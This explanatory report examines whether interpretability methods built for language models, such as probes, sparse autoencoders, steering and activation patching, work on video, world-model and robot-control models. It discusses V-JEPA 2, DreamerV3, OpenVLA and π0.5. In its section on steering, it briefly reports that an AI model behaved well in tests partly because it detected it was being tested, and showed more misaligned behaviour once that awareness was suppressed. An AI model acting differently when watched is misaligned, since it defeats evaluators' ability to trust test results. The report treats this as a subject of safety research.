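# Do interpretability tools built for text transformers work on video, latent-prediction and robot-control models?

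## The tools and the models

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output by examining the numbers the network computes in between. Researchers built most of the current tools on language models. These models take in and produce text, so a person can read both the input and the output and check any claim about the intermediate computation against them.

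Researchers now use interpretability tools built for text transformers on models that take in video and produce predicted frames, internal codes or robot movements. Whether each tool works on these models depends on what it assumes about the model, and those assumptions are easiest to see in text transformers.

### Inside a text transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually with tens of thousands of entries. The model has a table with one vector for each entry and looks up the vector for each token, so a ten-word sentence becomes a list of about ten vectors.

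A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it (leaving out some rescaling):

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{feedforward}(x)$$

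This running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and most of the tools below read from it or write to it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams hold 512 and 1,024 numbers per position. The numbers a network computes at any layer for a given input are called activations.

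After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with every entry in the vocabulary and gives each entry a score, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

### Reading activations and changing them

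*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual tools share a few basic operations: reading an activation, sometimes overwriting it, and observing the effect.

A probe only reads. It is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some chosen property from activations while the model's own weights stay frozen. The linear version computes

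$$\hat{y} = w^\top x + b$$

where $x$ is the activation and training sets only $w$ and $b$. In text, a probe might take the residual stream at a noun and predict whether the noun is singular or plural. Researchers often prefer the linear form because a larger probe could work the answer out for itself from raw ingredients, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

A probe needs someone to choose the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. The motive for it is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the network represents more properties than it has dimensions and gives each one a direction that overlaps with others. An SAE looks for those directions. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

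$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, c = \sum_i c_i d_i \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1 \qquad \text{(loss)}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is a direction in activation space, and $c_i$ is how strongly that direction is present on the current input. A direction together with its strength is called a feature. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of all features, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Cunningham and colleagues use the same matrix, transposed, for encoder and decoder, and fix the length of every dictionary vector. Without the fixed length, training could reduce the penalty just by making the vectors longer and the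 strengths smaller.

Many later SAEs enforce sparsity with a top-k rule instead. The encoder computes $W_e x + b$ as before, keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. With $k = 64$, every activation becomes a sum of at most 64 dictionary entries, however large the dictionary is. The researcher chooses the sparsity directly, so there is little need for the penalty term.

Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that shows what a good result looks like in text. It is active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it from the residual stream mainly lowers the score for "s" as the next token. The researchers could name the feature from the tokens that activate it, then confirm the name from the tokens it makes more likely.

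Steering is the simplest way to write to a model. While the model runs, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations at some layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ may be an SAE feature's direction, a probe's weights, or the average difference between activations on two sets of inputs, and $\alpha$ controls the strength. If $v$ is active on French text, adding it while the model continues an English sentence should switch the continuation to French. If the continuation stays in English, the direction may correlate with French without the model using it to produce French.

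Activation patching also overwrites, but with activations from another run of the same model. Take a sentence that Cunningham and colleagues use, "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a competent model completes with "Bob". That is the clean run. For the corrupted run, the researcher replaces the first "Bob" with "Vanessa", and the completion changes. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run but copies in, at one layer and one position, the activation saved from the clean run. If "Bob" comes back, that activation carries the information that matters. Challagundla and colleagues give the usual score:

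$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_\text{patched} - m_\text{corrupted}}{m_\text{clean} - m_\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $m$ is any measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Vanessa". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching. Recovery is then 3/6, or one half. A patch can also change only part of the vector. Cunningham and colleagues move the activations toward those of the altered sentence by changing only selected SAE features. For each feature, they take the difference in its strength between the two runs, multiply it by the feature's direction and add the result to the residual stream. Either way, the method needs two inputs that match position by position except for the one thing under study, which in sentences can be achieved by changing a name.

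Attribution scores each input part or network component by its contribution to an output. When a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a sensible attribution should give "keys" a high score and "cabinet" a low one. The simplest method deletes one part at a time and measures how much the output changes. Faster methods, such as integrated gradients and attribution patching, use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each number inside the model. Researchers also use these scores to search for circuits, small sets of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation.

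### From words to patches

A video transformer keeps a text transformer's stack of layers and residual stream, but its input tokens don't come from a vocabulary. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 is typical. It cuts each clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). With three colour values per pixel, a block holds 1,536 numbers, which a learned map turns into one vector of the model's working width, called a patch token. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses blocks of the same size.

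The tokens are blocks of pixels rather than words, and their number grows quickly with clip length and resolution. A 16-frame clip at 256 by 256 pixels has 256 patches in each frame. A model that divides each frame separately handles 4,096 tokens, and one whose blocks span two frames, like V-JEPA 2, handles 2,048. At the larger setting that Assran and colleagues also train on, 64 frames at 384 by 384 pixels, V-JEPA 2 handles 18,432.

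Video models also have no fixed list that says what each patch token stands for. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) name this as one of the basic differences from language in *Prisma*, a paper on an interpretability toolkit for vision models. The word "mug" is the same vocabulary entry wherever it occurs, but a mug in a video covers several patches, whose pixel values differ from one another and change with the light. Information also flows differently. A language model passes it only from earlier positions to later ones, but in encoders such as VideoMAE every patch token can draw on every other, including those from later frames.

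One video clip yields thousands of vectors per layer but often has only one label, so researchers must decide how to use those vectors even for a simple probe. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, average all patch tokens into one vector before fitting a linear probe. Because averaging can hide where and when something happened, they also train a more flexible probe that keeps the patches separate.

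### Models that learn by filling in video

V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE both learn by filling in blocks removed from video clips, but they have different prediction targets.

VideoMAE is trained to predict the pixels of blocks removed from a video. Tong and colleagues remove 90 to 95 percent of the blocks, far more than is usual for still images, because neighbouring frames are so alike that the model could otherwise fill a gap by copying. They remove the same places in every frame so that the model can't copy a motionless object from an earlier or later frame. An encoder processes the remaining blocks, and a smaller decoder reconstructs the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on those pixels. After training, researchers discard the decoder and use the encoder, which outputs one vector per patch token.

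For V-JEPA 2 the answer is itself a set of vectors inside the model. This is latent prediction: training a model to predict its own internal representation of missing or future input instead of the pixels. The objective in Assran and colleagues is

$$\min\; \lVert P(\Delta_y, E(x)) - \text{sg}(\bar{E}(y)) \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with blocks missing and $y$ the complete clip. The encoder $E$ processes the visible blocks. The predictor $P$ receives the result together with markers $\Delta_y$ for the places that are missing, and outputs a vector for each such place. The target comes from $\bar{E}$, a copy of the encoder whose weights trail behind as a moving average, and "sg" means that training does not adjust the model through the target. These two precautions guard against a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every patch the same vector and every prediction comes out right.

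The argument for this design is that much of a video is unpredictable and unimportant. A pixel loss penalizes the model for misplacing any leaf on a tree, while a latent loss lets it ignore the leaves and still represent the path of a moving ball. The drawback for interpretability is that V-JEPA 2 predicts vectors and has no built-in way to display them, whereas VideoMAE's decoder at least produces a picture that a person can look at.

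Assran and colleagues also build a version for robots, V-JEPA 2-AC. They freeze the encoder and train a new predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor takes the current frame's representation, the arm's position and a proposed action, and predicts the next frame's representation. A planner can search for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the representation of a goal image.

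### Diffusion

Most video generators use diffusion. During training, a program adds different amounts of random noise to clean images or clips, and the network learns to recover the clean versions. To generate a new image or clip, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, use this to simulate video games. Their model, DIAMOND, receives a noisy version of the next frame along with the past frames and the player's actions, and its loss is the squared difference between its output and the true next frame:

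$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x^{\tau}_{t+1}, \tau, x_{\le t}, a_{\le t}) - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The model has two kinds of time, with $t$ counting frames and $\tau$ marking the stage of noise removal. This complicates the use of every tool above, because a language model has one activation at a given layer and position for a given text, while a diffusion model has a different one at each denoising step. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues exclude diffusion generators from their study for this reason and examine only encoders. In addition, DIAMOND's network is a U-Net, an older image architecture without a transformer's sequence of tokens.

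### World models for reinforcement learning

DIAMOND is part of the research on world models, which are learned models whose internal state can be used to predict how an environment will change. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a world model lets the agent practise on predicted experience as well as real experience, which is slow or expensive to collect. A rollout is one complete run of a policy or world model over many steps.

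DreamerV3 is not a transformer at all. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give it a recurrent state $h_t$, which carries a summary of the past, and a latent code $z_t$ made of discrete choices, which describes the present input. The state moves forward by

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

with $a$ the action. From $h_t$ alone the model guesses the next code, and training pulls that guess towards the code that the encoder computes from the real frame. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together it predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and it reconstructs the input. Two further networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, learn from rollouts of these states without any images. An analyst has one compact state per time step to examine, and no patch tokens.

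IRIS is much closer to a language model. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, first train an autoencoder that turns each frame into a short row of tokens by replacing each of the encoder's output vectors with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A GPT-like transformer then reads alternating blocks of frame tokens and actions, and predicts the next frame's tokens one by one, plus the reward and whether the game ends. As in text, the vocabulary is finite and each possible next token gets a probability. But no person chose the codebook entries, and an analyst can't look up what an entry means.

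### Robot policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), developers usually build one by taking a model already trained on images and text and fine-tuning it on robot data.

OpenVLA produces robot actions the way a language model produces text, by predicting tokens. It passes an image through two vision encoders, maps the resulting patch vectors into the input space of the language model Llama 2, and adds the instruction as ordinary text. It then outputs seven tokens. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), three stand for the movement of the robot's hand through space, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that, for each of the seven quantities, the developers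 divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data into 256 equal bins and assigned a token to each bin. Llama's tokenizer had too few spare slots, so they overwrote the 256 least used entries in its vocabulary. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, applied only to the action tokens. Formally, then, tools that work on next-token probabilities can still be applied, although the tokens now represent distances and angles.

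π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, gives up that convenience. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, first train a single transformer with discrete action tokens, then add a separate set of weights, the action expert, that outputs continuous numbers. The design comes from the preceding model, where *π0* (2024) puts the action expert at 300 million parameters beside a vision-language model of 3 billion. It generates movements by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In training, a program blends a demonstrated sequence of actions $a$ with random noise $\omega$,

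$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

and the action expert learns to predict the difference $\omega - a$. At run time the model starts from noise and removes the predicted difference in ten steps. In the version that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines, the action expert has 18 layers and each pass yields 50 consecutive actions of seven numbers each. No vocabulary is involved at this end of the model. Before it acts, π0.5 also writes out a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", so one part of its output remains readable.

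Interpretability tools built for language models are easier to apply to OpenVLA's design than to π0.5's. However, π0.5's design is more representative because it uses flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the current default in frontier systems.

| Model | Input | Training target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Video with blocks removed | The model's own vectors for the missing blocks | One vector per patch token |
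| VideoMAE | Video with 90–95% of blocks removed | Pixels of the missing blocks | One vector per patch token, once the decoder is gone |
| DreamerV3 | Current frame, previous state and action | Next latent code, reward, continuation, the frame itself | A latent state; a separate actor picks the action |
| IRIS | Codebook tokens for past frames, actions | Next frame's tokens, reward, end of episode | A probability for each codebook entry |
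| DIAMOND | Past frames and actions, noisy next frame | Clean next frame | Pixels |
| OpenVLA | One image, an instruction | Demonstrated action as tokens | Seven action tokens |
| π0.5 | Several images, joint positions, an instruction | Text and action tokens, then the noise-to-action difference | A subtask in words and a series of continuous movements |

The last two rows differ in kind from the others. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, sorts models by what they output: a world model predicts future states or observations, and a policy selects actions. A VLA is a policy by this definition. It learns by imitation. Training raises the probability of the action a demonstrator took, given the images and the instruction, and the standard loss has no term for predicting the next image. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) concludes that a VLA therefore proposes plausible actions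 without checking where they lead. Some newer VLAs also predict the future, but Kadam and Parsa find only two among the 22 models they compare.

However, this report defines a world model in terms of internal state, and a network can encode information that its loss doesn't explicitly target. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) argue from probes that OpenVLA encodes how the scene changes from one state to the next. The case for calling a VLA a world model is therefore arguable at best and depends on how much a successful probe can prove.

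Vision-language-action models (VLAs) belong in the comparison either way. They are largely language models, but they turn words into movements, so if a tool fails on them, the transformer architecture alone does not explain the failure. They have also been studied on a large scale: *Not All Features Are Created Equal* covers more than 520 SAEs and 420,000 robot episodes. And they run in a closed loop, where each movement changes the next camera image. Editing their activations can have physical effects, such as a cup falling to the floor, while the same edit in a video encoder changes only a vector.

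## What "continuous" and "transfer" mean here

"Continuous" can describe a model's input, its training target, its output, the quantity it represents, or time. A model can be continuous in one of these ways and discrete in another, so the contrast between discrete language and a continuous physical world doesn't capture the whole difference between text models and video, latent-prediction and robot-control models.

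### Five things called continuous

A text model takes entries from a fixed vocabulary as input, while a video model takes pixel values. An ordinary video file allows only 256 levels for each colour, so pixel values are not strictly continuous, but the order of the levels matters more. Brightness 120 looks almost the same as brightness 121, whereas vocabulary entries 120 and 121 may have nothing in common.

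The training target can differ from the input. DreamerV3 takes in pixels, but part of its target is a discrete code. The first Dreamer used a continuous code, as Challagundla and colleagues note, and later versions switched to discrete ones.

OpenVLA's output is discrete, but it represents distances and angles. If a hand movement can range from −1 to +1 centimetre, each of the 256 bins is about 0.08 millimetres wide. Neighbouring bins represent nearly the same movement, but the next-token loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct bin. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on neighbouring bins or distant ones.

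In this sense, "continuous" describes the quantity being represented, whatever the model's format. A text model has to handle a speed when it continues "The train was doing 80 km/h and slowed to", and a video model has to handle yes-or-no facts, such as whether a cup is on the table. This sense matters most for SAEs, because their sparsity rule suits properties that are absent from most inputs, such as the presence of an apostrophe. Speed and direction fit that rule less well because every moving object has both. Angles add a complication because they wrap around, so 359 degrees is next to 1 degree, and a straight line can't represent that.

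All of these models work in time steps, whether tokens, frames or actions, but they differ in how much successive steps resemble each other. Neighbouring words usually differ, while neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and the same mug may stay in view for hundreds of frames.

| Model | Input | Training target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text transformer | Discrete | Discrete | Discrete |
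| IRIS | Discrete | Mostly discrete | Mostly discrete |
| OpenVLA | Pixels and words | Discrete | Discrete |
| DreamerV3 | Continuous, when it gets images | Both | Both |
| π0.5 | Pixels, joint positions and words | Both | Both |
| V-JEPA 2 | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |

The activations are continuous in every row, including the first. Probes, SAEs and steering vectors already work on lists of real numbers in text models. These tools depend on words mainly at the two ends of the model, where researchers prepare the inputs and interpret the outputs.

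### Four tests of transfer

"Transfer" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that some code runs on a new model, or that a finding about language models also holds for robot policies. Four tests, each harder to pass than the last, distinguish these claims.

1. The running test: the method runs and produces a result, such as a trained SAE or a probe's score. A network with random weights can pass.
2. The control test: the method finds structure that simple controls do not explain. For a probe, the controls might be the same probe on raw pixels, on an untrained copy of the network, or with shuffled labels. For an SAE, one control is a dictionary of random directions.
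3. The intervention test: changing what the method found changes the output as the researchers predicted, and by more than a comparable random change does.
4. The rollout test: the finding still holds over many steps of running. An edit that raises a robot's arm correctly in one step may, fifty steps later, have moved the camera to a view unlike anything in the training data.

A probe often passes the control test but fails the intervention test, because a network can carry information that it never uses. The rollout test requires a model that can feed its own predictions back in as input. V-JEPA 2-AC can do this, but V-JEPA 2's encoder only turns a clip into vectors.

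In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied the intervention test to a text model. They looked for SAE features that the language model Gemma-2-2B uses for tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They kept the features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, then set them to zero and measured accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of arbitrary words and the model has to give the right label. Removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. In 20 control runs, the researchers instead removed nine other features with similar frequency and strength, and accuracy averaged 93.6%. The chosen features did more damage than the controls in all twelve combinations of task and SAE type, though in the weakest case accuracy fell by 4.3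 percentage points.

### Is the barrier only software?

Challagundla and colleagues argue that researchers have to rewrite their tools for each new world model because of the available software, not because the models are so different. Since the tools use the same read-and-overwrite operations, one library could in principle serve every model. TransformerLens, a widely used library for language models, offers these operations but expects a stack of attention blocks and a sequence of tokens. It doesn't support actions, environment steps or imagined futures.

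Their own library, WorldModelLens, requires every model to have four functions, which encode an observation, move the state forward one step (with or without an action), supply an initial state, and sample a latent code. Five more are optional: reconstructing the observation, predicting the reward, predicting whether the episode continues, choosing an action, and estimating future reward. DreamerV3 has all five, while I-JEPA, a still-image relative of V-JEPA 2 that predicts representations of hidden parts of a picture, has none. Analyses refer to each activation by its name and time step, so the same patching code can work on both models. The library can also replay a recorded run with one activation changed and measure the effect on the model's predicted future, which is the kind of measurement the rollout test needs.

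The slowdown looks manageable. One step of I-JEPA takes 202.5 milliseconds alone and 227.4 with the library attached but idle, about 12% longer. Saving every activation takes 6.7 times as long as running the model alone. Challagundla and colleagues describe these timings as provisional.

There is less evidence for the larger argument. The library has adapters for nine models, including IRIS and DreamerV3, but some adapters re-implement a model's design instead of loading its published weights. The only full demonstration is on I-JEPA, and none of the nine models is a diffusion generator or a VLA.

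That demonstration compares two ways of ranking the visible patches by their importance to a prediction. One uses attention weights, and the other uses integrated gradients, which add up the gradient over 50 steps between an average input and the real one. The two rankings hardly agree, and in three of the predictor's four layers their correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Challagundla and colleagues conclude that the patches with the most attention are often not the ones that matter causally. However, this treats integrated gradients as the correct answer, and they are only an estimate. Deleting the patches each method ranks highest, with random patches as a control, would show which ranking to trust. The library includes a deletion-based score, but the demonstration doesn't report it.

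WorldModelLens therefore passes the running test on I-JEPA and probably would on the other eight. Its published results don't cover the control or intervention tests, and the rollout test doesn't apply to a model of single images. The software argument is sound but limited, because a common interface can't supply a matched pair of videos or establish what a feature means.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues are more cautious in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They write that insights from language models "do not trivially transfer" to VLAs, partly because VLAs have several kinds of input and output and often join a transformer to a diffusion-style action generator. This is compatible with the software argument, because their claim is about findings and the software argument is about methods. Being more like a language model also doesn't guarantee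 that a model is easier to read. Their linear probes recover action-related properties well from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA, which is closer to a language model in that it uses discrete action tokens.

### How well the tools work on text

The fair standard for transfer is what the tools achieve on language models now, which is less than many researchers hoped for in 2023. If a video SAE loses to a simple baseline, that doesn't count as a failure to transfer when text SAEs lose to the same baseline.

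Steering has caused the most public dispute. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a model can follow ordinary instructions while also bringing in a concept such as baseball. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines beat SAEs and that prompting the model worked best.

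Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) respond in *Steering LLMs?* that the features were poorly labelled. They relabelled features in Gemma-2-9b by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given user tag, and they tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. The gain also required labelled data, and SAEs were attractive mainly because they could work without it.

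Their procedure includes a step that matters for any model. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so they add the missing part back after the edit. If they set feature $i$ from its natural strength $c_i$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, the new activation is

$$x' = \hat{x} + (\alpha - c_i)\,d_i + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (\alpha - c_i)\,d_i$$

The reconstruction cancels out, leaving ordinary steering along $d_i$ with a strength that depends on the input. Without this correction, the damage from poor reconstruction, which can be large, would mix with the effect of the edit. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

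It is also unclear whether SAEs find the units that a network uses. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose, which reports in its title that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Hoang and colleagues describe a more awkward finding by Korznikov and colleagues, who froze parts of an SAE at random values and got performance comparable to full training on some standard measures. This is a problem for the control test even on text, and any SAE result on video needs the same comparison with a partly random SAE.

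A single feature can have unreliable effects even when a set of features clearly matters. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. Few features pushed the output in a consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features involved in copying or rule-following, where the right answer changes with the prompt. A researcher can therefore name a feature correctly and show that it matters but still be unable to predict what adding it will do.

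*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* questions whether the extra dictionary is necessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The essay reports higher figures for the last layer of an updated image classifier. If this holds up, the usual reason for using SAEs is much weaker, for vision as well as text. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the minimum activation counted and on what qualifies as one job.

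Circuit tracing goes further than an SAE by connecting features to each other. It relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a feed-forward layer does to its input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for a single fixed prompt. The program draws a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output logits, and gives each connection the weight

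$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is its linear effect on the target. A feature with strength 2 and an effect of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The program deletes the negligible connections, and human experts work out the circuit from the rest. The method has critics too. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a post by Lange and colleagues, who argue that training gives cross-layer transcoders, a common variant, an incentive to learn circuits that are unfaithful to the original model.

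In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given SAEs a lower priority. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but found that a purpose-built dataset works better when researchers already know what they want to study. One of its examples comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, partly because it could detect that it was being tested. Subtracting a steering vector for that awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%, and SAEs did no better than the plain vector. The DeepMind team is more positive about circuit tracing, which it recommends as a standard tool wherever trained transcoders already exist.

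Anthropic's team made a similar change. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. It hasn't dropped SAEs, though. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a project on a new variant.

Some newer tools depend more on language than SAEs do. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's October update improves, turns an activation at a middle layer into a list of vocabulary tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both networks start as copies of the language model under study. A copy of V-JEPA 2 could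 not take either role, because it neither reads nor writes text.

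## Probing: what can be read out, and what that shows

Suppose a linear probe reads the speed of a ball from a video model's activations almost perfectly. The usual conclusion is that the model represents speed and uses it. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The probe still works on new inputs, including inputs that differ from its training data in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the camera angle.
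2. The score comes from speed itself and not from something that goes with speed in the dataset, such as how close the ball gets to the edge of the picture.
3. Training the network made speed readable. The probe couldn't have read it equally well from raw pixels or an untrained network, and it didn't work speed out for itself from simpler ingredients.
4. Later layers, or another model that receives the activations, use the information to produce an output.

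Without the last premise, the probe shows at most that the model represents speed.

One standard check on language-model probes doesn't carry over to video. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed giving every word a random but fixed label and training the same probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on them as on the real labels, it is flexible enough to memorise, and its score on the real labels means little. The check works because the same words recur in new sentences. A patch of video almost never recurs exactly, so video researchers have to build their controls from altered clips, untrained networks and raw pixels.

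### Where physics becomes readable

Video models show behaviour that a probe might help explain. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, reliably distinguishes videos that obey the laws of physics from videos that break them. Even a version with 115 million parameters did better than chance.

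Joseph and colleagues looked for the layers where this ability appears. They used IntPhys, a set of computer-generated videos in matched pairs, one possible and one impossible. In the impossible version, an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone, or a moving object reverses its path. The two versions differ only at a single frame, so texture and colour can't be used to tell them apart. The researchers trained a linear probe at every layer, on the average of all patch tokens, to classify videos as possible or impossible.

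In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 that Joseph and colleagues tested, accuracy stays near chance (50%) through the early layers, then jumps to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. Accuracy peaks in the middle third and declines towards the output. They call the region of the jump the Physics Emergence Zone. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model has a similar transition, so the jump doesn't require latent prediction, but the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models don't show it reliably.

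IntPhys has only yes-or-no labels. To study quantities, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, plus 280 clips of an accelerating ball. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction only from the Physics Emergence Zone onwards. The same pattern appears in CLEVRER, a dataset of videos with several colliding objects, but the scores are much lower, with an R² for single objects of roughly 0.35 at most.

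"Emergence" here means that physical variables become easier for a linear probe to read at this depth, not that the network first has the information there. The information is present from the start, since the pixels contain it. Joseph and colleagues wrote that the variables become "accessible" at this depth in the February 2026 preprint, and "linearly accessible" in the ICML version, published in July. The second wording fits their evidence better. They also trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on the output of each layer and measured how well it separated possible from impossible videos. The middle layers did best, but even layer 0 did well.

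To check whether the jump a third of the way in was specific to physics, Joseph and colleagues probed the same layers for other tasks. They found no such jump for counting objects, classifying still photographs or classifying everyday actions, but they did find one for detecting whether a clip's frames are in the right order. They conclude that the zone is specific to tasks that require following events over time. These results support a claim about continuity more than one about physics. An object that vanishes or turns round interrupts a smooth clip, as shuffled frames do, and the plausibility probe may be detecting the interruption.

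These controls compare tasks and layers, but the paper doesn't include the same probes on an untrained network or on raw pixels. Those missing controls matter most for speed, which is readable so early that it could come almost directly from the pixels. They matter less for plausibility, because probes on V-JEPA 2's early layers perform at chance, which is some evidence that plausibility can't be read directly from the pixels.

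### Does plausibility depend on direction?

Direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth. Joseph and colleagues tested whether the network works out direction first and then uses it to judge plausibility, as a physics engine would. They compared the parts of activation space that the two kinds of probe rely on. For each property, they trained a probe, removed the component of the activations along its weights, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until the probes failed. The weights of all the probes for a property span a subspace.

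From the jump until shortly before the output, the average angle between the plausibility and direction subspaces is about 69° to 75°, and between the plausibility and speed subspaces it is 80° to 83°. An average angle of 90° would mean no overlap.

Two unrelated subspaces also meet at large angles when the space has many dimensions. If one has $k$ of the $d$ dimensions, the share of a random second subspace that falls inside it is on average

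$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{k}{d}$$

At layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2 model tested, the direction subspace takes up 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so a 13.3% overlap with plausibility is expected by chance. The measured overlap is 12.9%. In the last four layers, the direction subspace has 400 dimensions, and the overlap of 39% is again what would be expected by chance. The angle between direction and plausibility drops to about 52° in those layers, but this is not evidence that the two become more similar, because the larger subspace accounts for it.

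Joseph and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that the probes for motion direction and those for plausibility rely on unrelated directions in activation space. They conclude that the network does not reuse motion direction to judge plausibility, but the evidence does not establish this. A network could compute plausibility from motion direction and write the result to a part of activation space unrelated to the part it read from. The angle between the two sets of probes would then be at chance level even though plausibility depended on motion direction. The two sets also come from different videos, rolling balls for motion direction and IntPhys scenes for plausibility. To find out whether plausibility depends on motion direction, researchers would have to change motion direction inside the network and see whether plausibility changes.

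### What averaging over patches hides

Most of these results come from probes on averaged patch tokens. For a 16-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels, V-JEPA 2 produces 1,568 tokens, 196 for each of eight time steps. A ball that covers four patches at each step takes up 32 tokens, or 2% of the average. Averaging also discards each token's position in the clip, except for what the network has already encoded in the vectors.

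Joseph and colleagues probed patches one at a time and found that early layers already contain signals about direction, but in fragments tied to particular places in the frame. A probe on the patch average can combine these fragments and do moderately well. A probe on a single patch fails until layer 8, where direction suddenly becomes readable from patches across the whole frame. At about the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame starts to work on the other half. For direction, the transition is therefore largely a change from a local format to a global one. It looks abrupt with the single-patch probe but gradual with the averaged probe.

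In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of probe on the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families and on LTX-Video, a diffusion generator. They trained a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with hidden layers, on averaged tokens. The third, a temporal attention probe, is a small transformer that receives the tokens separately.

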